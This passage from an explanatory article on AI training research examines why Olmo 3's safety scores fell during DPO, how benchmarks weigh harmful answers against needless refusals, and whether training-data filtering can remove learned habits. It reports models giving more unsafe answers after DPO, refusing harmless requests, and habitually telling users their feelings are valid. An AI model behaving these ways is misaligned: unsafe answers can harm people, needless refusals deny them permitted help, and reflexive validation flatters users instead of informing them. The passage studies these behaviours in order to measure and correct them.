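*Olmo 3* reports that the model's safety score rose slightly at the DPO stage, which seems to contradict these findings. That score averages a set of benchmarks inherited from OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, while Bhalla and colleagues used a different set and their own reproduction of the DPO model. Such averages can differ for the same model, because safety tests often penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

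The results for Olmo 3 7B illustrate this. Bhalla and colleagues' safety average fell from 87.4 to 83.0 during DPO, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 89.6% to 98.0%. They reported the second figure separately. A single score that weighted both equally would have risen from 88.5 to 90.5, and a combined score rises here if harmless requests have more than about 34% of the weight. This scoring choice is a likely explanation for the disagreement, though differences in the harmful prompts and sampling settings may also have contributed.

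*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) supports the finding of a regression with results from the released 7-billion-parameter models, so the reproduction can't be the whole cause. DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and the Think (reasoning) versions. On one benchmark, the Instruct model's rate rose from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% at the end of training, and on another it rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. The base model's rates were 39.0% and 35.4%, so DPO undid only a small part of the improvement from SFT.

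### Where tracing fails

Refusals may be unusually easy to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from a small version of Olmo 3's SFT stage, with 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples using several methods, including activations, gradients and an AI judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random, but for refusal it clearly did.

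Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words for feelings or concerns, but removing the top 10% did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Deleting all the bold formatting from the data didn't reduce the model's use of bold either. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits before SFT, as part of a general picture of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. SFT has no rejected answers, so the result may not carry over fully to DPO. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, some repairs returned formatting to near its pre-DPO level, but the fan-fiction result closely resembles the failures that Rosser and Lee describe.

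A ranking also always puts some pairs at the top, even if none of them caused the behaviour. To check whether the highest-ranked pairs did, researchers have to retrain without them and compare the result with that of retraining without the same number of randomly chosen pairs, as Xiao and Aranguri did. *Concept Influence*, which describes a related method, reports that traditional influence methods can highlight groups of legal or tax documents merely because those words appeared in the prompt.

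Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. The datasets were public and familiar to researchers. A company with a closed model could apply the same methods to its own data, but outsiders could not check the result. Goodfire sells a product based on predictive data debugging, so tests by other groups on new datasets would be especially valuable.

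A model can learn unintended lessons even from correctly ordered pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, likelihood displacement reduced refusals although no pair ranked a non-refusal above a refusal. A search for pairs that reward compliance would therefore have found nothing to remove.
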